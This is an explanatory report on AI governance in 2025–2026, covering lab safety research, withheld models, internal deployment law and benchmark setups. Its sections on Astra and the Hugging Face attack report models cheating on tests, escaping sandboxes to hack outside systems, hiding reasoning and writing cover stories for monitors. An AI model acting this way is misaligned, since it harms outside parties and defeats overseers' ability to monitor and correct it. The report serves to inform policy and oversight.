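Flattery is one of many problems that matter mainly once people use a model in daily life. Strauss, Moure and colleagues found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that companies publish little about such problems. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that researchers at five companies and six American universities had published between January 2020 and March 2025. A keyword search removed about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to pick out the 1,178 papers that were really about safety or reliability and to sort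 them into eight categories by title and abstract.

Company research was increasingly concentrated on two categories, alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and testing, and most of that work took place before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks in use. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among them. Some of their counts appear below, with each as a share of all the universities' or companies' papers on generative AI:

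| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and addictiveness | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Paying customers are most likely to care about accuracy, and companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to it as universities did. This fits the argument that sales encourage reliability. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer, and the share of company papers about it was about a third of the universities' share. However, the numbers are small, and companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety or reliability overall (about 16%) than universities did (12%).

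Strauss and colleagues think that commercial incentives explain much of the pattern, because a company has little reason to publicise the harm its products do. They also point to a concern with human extinction, which leads researchers to look for danger in the model itself instead of in how people use it. Access to data also matters, because academics cannot easily study conversations that only the companies hold. Universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the risky areas of use, compared with 4% for the companies.

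The method's keyword search of titles and abstracts misses papers that use other words, and its language model can misclassify a paper that touches on two subjects. The sample leaves out system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of each new model. Most importantly, the method counts only what companies publish, so it would have missed OpenAI's unfinished research on emotional reliance and any safety work that a company keeps secret.

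The sample also ends a month before the flattering update. Safety papers have since become much more common at the big machine-learning conferences, making up about 8% of accepted papers in 2026. The largest topics are still how models work internally and how to train them to behave well.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that the company gave the model to just over 40 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source systems. In tests the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one in the security-focused system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It could also write programs to exploit the flaws it found.

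Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its most capable model to the organisations testing it, when it could have charged many customers for access. This is good evidence that a company that depends on sales can still hold a model back.

Withholding the model may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team that tests for dangerous abilities, said Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. He also expected other companies to need between six and 18 months to release something similar, so Anthropic could wait without immediately losing customers, though Axios' sources said OpenAI was already finishing a comparable model, which it also planned to restrict. The testers included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, which are valuable customers for any AI company, and announcing that a model is too dangerous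 to sell also advertises its capabilities.

These advantages do not mean that Anthropic invented the danger. Before the announcement, it had tried the model with an even smaller group, and Graham said their feedback was "overwhelmingly clear" and led to the limited release. This was iterative deployment on a scale small enough for a dangerous model. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that blocked most dangerous uses and many harmless ones.

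### Four weeks in August

OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer about the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. This is compatible with the framework if the new rules were adequate, but OpenAI both wrote the rules and judged whether they were adequate.

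OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also extended its automatic monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

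The delay seems to have improved the product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of trials and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. If the released model did misbehave, it might therefore be harder for OpenAI's monitors to catch.

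The slowdown counts against the claim that commercial companies always put speed first, because OpenAI accepted extra costs while its main competitor kept going. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic had just said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and it released an improved Fable two days before Astra came out.

But OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. It says it paused partly because its other models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for developers, in July. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and stricter rules just as the company was preparing to sell shares. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thinks OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. On this account, commercial pressure favoured caution, but only after a public accident.

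Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. She argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than aim for a delay of fixed length. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether 27 days was enough to meet that standard.

### The dispute over safety teams

It is also unclear who at OpenAI made the decision in August. Critics say the company had by then broken up the team best placed to make it. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four team closures: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them.

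TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly before it slowed Astra. According to the report, OpenAI said it was streamlining before its share offering. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team until he quit in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

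OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded its preparedness team and that it had strong leaders for research on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-improving AI, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW kept its article with OpenAI's denial at the top, and the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

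The two sides agree that separate leaders are now responsible for separate hazards, but disagree about whether this means the team has ended. The new arrangement could work well. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice a danger sooner, and people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But a central team can compare hazards, and its head, who doesn't work for the people trying to finish the product, can object to a release. Whether OpenAI's specialists can do these things depends on how much Jain supports them and whether the company's leaders listen to her.

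Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lost Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Losing so many experienced people in a short time is worrying whatever their reasons, but many executives outside safety left the same year, so the departures don't prove that the company was pushing safety aside. The slowdown of Astra doesn't prove that it wasn't, since a company can act carefully in August by following procedures that a team designed before July.

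### Fewer interventions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the same day OpenAI classed Astra as a Critical risk. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said programmers would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. It also said the biology safeguards would intervene 85% less often on harmless basic biology and medical questions than when Fable 5 came out.

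Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasted the two companies as both prepared to sell shares. Customers had complained about the interventions, and Joseph Perla, whose company directs users' requests to different AI models, told Axios that they were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

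Anthropic had already changed the biology safeguards on 7 August, and had told Axios as early as June that it was starting conservatively and would improve them, so the timing does not show that it weakened its safeguards to please investors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately began with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology, so that it could release Fable for other uses at once instead of holding the model back for weeks or months. It then consulted experts, rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter.

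Anthropic's plan served both safety and sales, and OpenAI adopted nearly the same plan. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work at first and said it would adjust them later. The contrast between a cautious OpenAI and a commercial Anthropic arose partly because Anthropic had released its model three months earlier and had already begun to relax its filter.

A filter may intervene less often because it has improved or because it has been weakened. Suppose users send 100,000 harmless questions about biology and 100 dangerous ones. The old filter blocks 20,000 of the harmless questions and misses one of the dangerous ones. A better filter blocks only 3,000 harmless questions and still misses just one dangerous one. If Anthropic had only loosened the old filter, the result might also be 3,000 harmless questions blocked, but with 20 dangerous ones missed. Users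 would see about 85% fewer interventions in either case.

Anthropic checked that the new biology filter still generally caught dangerous requests, and it paid two outside organisations to try to defeat the cybersecurity safeguards. It reports no evidence of a critical weakness in those safeguards. However, part of the fall in cybersecurity interventions came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software, though not write programs to exploit them. Defenders need to find flaws to repair them, but attackers also start by finding flaws. In April, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview partly because it was so good at finding them.

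Anthropic's announcement gives the fall in interventions but not the change in how many dangerous requests get through. An outside tester could measure that change by sending the same dangerous requests to the old filter and the new one.

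## Powerful systems that are used but never sold, and the rules for them

Filters like those on Fable 5.1 limit what customers can do with a model. A company's own staff often have fewer limits, and sometimes use a model that no customer can buy. Researchers call a company's use of a model within the company "internal deployment", whether or not the company ever releases the model.

AI companies routinely use models internally that the public doesn't have. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did. He also cites an estimate that in early 2026 the labs' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that internal models can also behave very differently from public ones. Some comply with any request because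 refusals get in the way of research. Staff may also let a model read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot could not do.

A powerful model that a company uses but never sells doesn't fit well into either view of general AI, as a research goal or as a commercial product. Researchers study a prototype to learn something, but a model that writes the company's software every day is used for ordinary work. It isn't a product either, since nobody pays for it, compares it with a competitor's or asks for a refund when it fails. It may be most like a machine that a carmaker builds for its own factory. No customer buys the machine, but it can injure a worker or start a fire next door, and rules about selling cars wouldn't prevent that.

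### Model 2

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including one it called only "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and tasks that the models carry out on their own. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which it described to Axios as one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release. An exploratory model can still be heavily used, because staff can start working with an experiment that turns out to be useful without anyone deciding that the research is over.

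In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reviewed the report and found that Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depended on the test. Model 2 scored 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, but it led by only 1.5 points, or about a month's progress, on a broader index of ability. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work, or may have thought it too dangerous to sell or too useful to competitors. Researchers at other labs can use a model once it is on sale, so one that is unusually good at AI research may be worth more to its developer unsold.

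Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would act against its intentions when the stakes were high as "very low". It raised that rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident in its estimate, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models. It had the same problem in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's judgement about automated research that month rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all agreed, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed.

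Anthropic publishes a system card each time it releases a model, so Model 2 will not get one unless the company decides to release it. The public knows about Model 2 only because Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to risk reports that cover internal models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had weakened the safeguards that normally make them refuse to do this, so it could measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) says the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security staff also noticed unusual activity. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

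One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was more capable, and OpenAI described it as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that an internal-only research model played the broadest confirmed part in the attack, according to OpenAI's later technical report. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype.

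This was research by almost any definition. OpenAI was trying to measure a danger, partly with a model that nobody could buy, and an outsider was harmed as a result. The incident is weaker evidence about the risks of everyday internal work, because OpenAI had given the models a hacking task and loosened their restraints. A model that helps staff write code usually has no such task, but it may have much wider access to the company's systems, so a failure, though rarer, could do more damage.

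Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape their test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. That is a low rate, about one in every 47,000 runs, but evidently still too high for a lab that runs so many. Mowshowitz is more troubled that Anthropic missed all three incidents when they happened and only reviewed its runs after the events at OpenAI.

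### Whether the best models should stay inside

By November some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their newest models could ever go on sale. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some staff wanted to keep future models internal, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Mills's sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for human monitors.

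An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders can't use it for fraud or hacking. But the model may still act against its makers' wishes, a thief may steal it, and an employee may misuse it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also points to the power that a few insiders could gain from a highly capable system that nobody outside oversees. And a company that never releases a model goes without the millions of users who would have found its faults.

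Staff told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Keeping the best models inside the company would not remove that temptation, because a company can sell what a model does without selling access to it. In one proposal Mills describes, labs would keep the models and provide customers in business, science and mathematics with products built on them. A drug company might buy a promising molecule and never learn which model had designed it. The lab would earn money from the model as it would from any product, but nobody outside the lab could test it.

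### Three gaps in the rules

Most of the laws that might cover such models follow the pattern of product safety law, in which a company takes on duties when it brings a product to market. Kwon and Casper compared four of them as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill in Congress. The three gaps they found were unclear scope, checks that suit a fixed product better than a changing system, and regulators who lack information.

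Both state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". It could refer to hours of use, the number of staff or how much the company relies on the results. Staff at Anthropic use Model 2 "heavily", so it must surely count. A model that thirty engineers have tried for two weeks is much harder to classify. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope may look small but have often held up legislation.

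Checks at a fixed time work well for a product that stays the same. A company sells one version of a model for months, partly because customers dislike surprises, but it can retrain an internal model every week and connect it to new tools. Suppose a company requires a new assessment only when a model improves by at least 5%, and its internal model improves by 3% a week. No single change reaches the limit, but after thirteen weeks the model is about 47% better than the one the company assessed (1.03¹³ ≈ 1.47).

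Brookings defends SB 53 against this sort of criticism, arguing that annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports amount to continuous oversight. They are better than a single check before release. But under both state laws and the EU's code of practice, the company largely decides which changes between reports matter. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring companies to compare each version with the last one they assessed, instead of with the previous week's. In the example, the company would then need a new assessment after two weeks.

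The lack of information is the most serious of the three, because it makes the others hard to correct. When a company releases a model, users, academics, journalists and competitors all find things out about it, whether or not the company wants them to. For an internal model, regulators and politicians depend on what the company tells them. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about its test incidents in August, and a follow-up letter from his office lists questions that he thought the company had not fully answered, including whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

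Outsiders can't close this gap just by testing a finished model. After its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, they might have learned to evade detection. Ruling this out takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which labs can choose to grant. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

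Charnock and colleagues also list what a company could report regularly: how long its internal models work without human direction, what share of changes to its training code a human expert reviews, and who has access. Companies object that such details would help competitors, and might also help a misbehaving model evade its monitors. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and giving regulators or auditors the details, which would meet most of the objection. A regulator could still object to what a company reports, but allowing that is the purpose of reporting.

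### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act applies when a company "places on the market" an AI system or a general-purpose model, or "puts into service" an AI system. These phrases don't obviously include a model that a company keeps to itself. The Act doesn't explicitly cover internal use, but Pistillo makes a good argument that it often applies.

His argument starts from the difference between a model and a system. A model can do little work until engineers connect it to files, tools and computers, which makes it part of an AI system. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a company that gives an AI coding system to its staff in Dublin seems to have put it into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count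 as placed on the market. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply even without a sale.

There are two difficulties. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not bind them. The same recital exempts a model from the duties if a company uses it only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's old invoices would probably qualify, but this would be much harder to argue for a model that writes most of the code in the company's products.

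The Act also has two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper, following Pistillo, think Article 2(6) is meant for cases such as a model that safety researchers have deliberately made faulty so they can study it. On that reading, a model that speeds up commercial development would not qualify, so Model 2 falls outside the exemption once it does the company's ordinary programming. OpenAI's prototype might have been exempt under either article if the company used it only for research.

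If only staff in San Francisco use a system, the company may not have put it into service in the EU. But the Act also applies to a foreign company when people use the system's output in the EU, so it could apply if the staff send results to colleagues in Dublin.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to compliancehub.wiki, it can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes, withdraw a model from the market and impose fines. Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, thinks the real test of the Act begins with this enforcement. In September it was still unsettled whether the Act covers internal models, and Andrš advised companies not to assume that such models are exempt.

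### Two state laws and a federal bill

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, directly covers internal use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that a large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every quarter. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report concerns.

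Lawmakers weakened the bill with amendments. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that they removed the assessments of internal models from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The amount is too small to deter such a company, though the penalty may still do so if the company cares about its reputation.

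A year after the law passed, California was still working out how to apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list open choices, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. That aim is sensible, but the companies' summaries contain their conclusions without the underlying test data, so officials will find them hard to check.

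New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is nearly the same as California's SB 53, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. They must also register with a state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, so officials will know which companies to watch, though not which models those companies have. The act lacks California's protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal an internal model that their company has not disclosed. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

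Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced AIREA in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than either state can obtain. The bill enforces these demands by banning developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its model in-house could therefore ignore the department for years. Officials would also need to know that a model existed before they could ask for it. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

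Other proposals address internal use. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

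### One model at four stages

Suppose a large Californian company with offices in New York and Dublin trains a model called Heron. It finishes training in March and gives Heron to its programmers. In June it lets 40 outside firms, some of them European, use the model in their own work, and in September it offers Heron to everyone. The table assumes that the RAISE Act is in force and that Congress has passed AIREA.

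| Stage | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | AIREA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Probably excluded as development | Published safety framework, plus registration in New York | Code, data and weights on request |
| **Internal coding work** | Probably covered once staff in Dublin use it | Risk review before "extensive" use and confidential quarterly summaries | Code, data and weights on request, but no ban on use |
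| **Access for 40 firms** | Covered, with a detailed report to the Commission | Public transparency report | No access for the firms until the company complies |
| **General release** | Updated report if abilities have changed materially | New report if the model has changed substantially | Continued compliance |

The company can't always wait until June to start its safety work. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to assess risks throughout the life of any model the Act covers, including during development. A signatory that plans to sell Heron in Europe therefore has to test it during training. The state laws' incident reporting rules also cover internal use.

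The most important divide in the table is between the second and third stages. Under the state laws, the public gets a report on Heron in June, three months after Heron began writing the company's software. In Europe, the rules that apply from March to June depend on whether Heron already counts as placed on the market under Recital 97. If it does, the company owes the Commission a detailed report on the model. Otherwise, the Commission will mainly see a general description of how the company manages risk.

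General release adds little under these laws, even though it is when Heron reaches millions of people. Its main legal effect is that far more customers may have claims under product liability and consumer law. If the company never lets an outsider use Heron, the last two rows never apply and the public never gets a report on it. Model 2 is in that position under California's law, although Anthropic chose to disclose it.

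### Whether research should be exempt

Lawmakers have good reasons to exempt research. People should not need an official's permission to investigate a question, and officials who approve experiments may prefer safe and familiar ones. A law that treated research models like products might also forbid some safety research, because researchers sometimes have to train a deceptive model to learn how to catch one.

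Cost is another reason not to require a full assessment of every prototype. If a lab trains 50 prototypes a year and each assessment takes five people four weeks, the total is 1,000 person-weeks, or about 20 people working all year, mostly on models that nobody will use again. Anthropic could afford this, but a new company might not. Most prototypes are also harmless, because they are weaker than models already on sale or because researchers run them for a day and delete them.

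Critics of a broad exemption reply that other sciences combine freedom with safety rules. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration before they test a drug on people. Scientists can still choose what to study, but they can't ignore the risk to others. The critics also distrust the research label, because any company can call a model a research prototype. Anthropic's description of Model 2 as part of its normal research and development was accurate even though staff were using it to write code.

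Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does instead of what the company calls it. Duties could begin when the company relies on the system's work, gives it access to sensitive parts of its network or runs it with weakened safeguards. These are good signs of danger, but regulators would have to trust the company to report them. A threshold based on total use would be easier to check. Suppose duties began after 10,000 hours of work. Six researchers who each tried a prototype for 40 hours would use 240 hours in total, so no duties would apply. A company that ran 1,000 copies as programmers would reach the threshold in ten hours. However, the threshold could come too late for a model that does damage in its first hour, and it could impose duties on a harmless model that runs for years.

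annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed number of days, beginning with ten and perhaps rising to 90. The rule would not apply to weak models, so most prototypes would escape it. Ten days would cost a lab about a sixth of the two months by which internal models led public ones in early 2026. Ninety days would be longer than the whole lead, so labs would have to release their models later or let customers have them before their own staff.

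Neither a limit on hours nor a waiting period would have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models broke out during a safety test. Such a test might use very few hours, and annawang's rule would permit it from the first day. To prevent another such attack, lawmakers would have to set standards for how companies confine models during testing and apply those standards to research.

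## How tests of general ability differ from tests of usefulness

Some of the tests that AI companies advertise measure general ability by giving a model problems unlike any it was trained on, while others measure usefulness by giving it work that somebody would pay for. The designers of both kinds have to decide what to measure, which tasks to use, what help the model may have, how to score its answers and what to report.

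ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark Brockman cited when he spoke of an "AGI era", is a test of general ability. Two well-known tests of usefulness are OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI.

### Unfamiliar games and paid work

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark therefore puts the model into small video games without instructions. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the model can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. It has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

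The designers wanted to test learning rather than knowledge, so they left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and bounce. The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. The games are a small sample of the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula, chosen by game designers.

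Ben Recht told Science News about the first ARC test, "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird." The test is weird on purpose, because familiar tasks would partly test what a model already knew. But Recht is right that skill at odd puzzles may not carry over to other tasks.

GDPval takes nearly the opposite approach. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to America's gross domestic product and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to look up the relevant standards online and then prepare a quote from a price list.

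The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The clients paid an average of about $600 per project, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features. Graders have to be able to judge the results by looking or listening, so the projects are mostly design, video and audio work.

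Neither set of tasks represents the whole economy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is so uneven and many tasks don't justify the price of the best model. Its benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, law and finance. This makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of the best models, but it leaves out too much economically valuable work to show whether AI outperforms people at most of it, as OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI requires.

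### One model, two setups

A model playing one of ARC-AGI-3's games needs to remember what it learned in earlier moves. ARC Prize tests this with two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features designed by the model's maker, which can preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long history.

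In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's figures as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail about the previous version, including what it cost to run the whole test at different levels of reasoning effort:

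| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

With the adapted setup, the model did almost as well at the lowest setting as at the highest. This suggests that it gained more from remembering earlier work than from reasoning longer about each move. Remembering also saved money, because the model used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted setup on the games it solved with both.

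OpenAI and ARC Prize had argued about this in August. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reran the test with its own memory features and claimed a higher score than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30%. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize answered that a fair comparison requires the same setup for every model. Both arguments are reasonable, and ARC Prize now uses both setups.

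A researcher comparing models may care more about the 70.3%, because the standard setup keeps the surrounding software the same. That setup also tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth remembering, which ARC Prize expects a future AGI to be able to do. A buyer may care more about the 100%, because if the product comes with memory features, a score without them doesn't measure what the buyer is paying for. The buyer would still need evidence that success at games carries over to work such as processing invoices.

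Scores measure progress only if they come from the same setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% compares two different tests. With the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted the 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Results* page also gives a single figure per model, and its 99.95% for GPT-6 is clearly not from the standard setup.

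The results of usefulness tests also depend on the setup. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour for projects that had taken people 29 hours on average, and they lacked much of the software they needed. Brand and Burnham thought the results probably understated what the models could do. The organisers later installed more software and extended the time limit considerably, but Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4% of the projects to a professional standard. The models couldn't use Photoshop even then, because it doesn't run on the operating system the organisers had chosen.

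### How graders turn answers into scores

ARC-AGI-3 has an exact scoring rule, which *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes. If people need h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is:

(h ÷ a)²

The score for each level is the number of actions people take divided by the number the model takes, squared. If people take 20 actions, a model that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 60 gets 11%. Squaring the ratio penalises a model that tries moves at random until something works. Later levels also count for more. If the six levels of a game have weights from 1 to 6, a model that finishes the first three in as many actions as people take and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or 29%.

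ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. The comparison leaves out people who gave up, and it counts only moves in the game. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, so it can match human efficiency on this measure and still be slow or expensive.

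There is no such formula for scoring a sales quote, so on GDPval, experts compare the model's work with a professional's and say which is better or whether they tie. OpenAI then reports how often the model won or tied. According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, human graders agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, so the scores depend partly on taste. On the Remote Labor Index, graders judge whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. A project that falls just short counts as a failure, whereas a model can earn partial credit on ARC-AGI-3.

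### What the scores have shown

| Test | At launch | Later top score |
|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-3** | Under 1% (March 2026) | 100% adapted, 70.3% standard (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| **GDPval** | Just under 50% (September 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| **Remote Labor Index** | 2.5% (October 2025) | About 16% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

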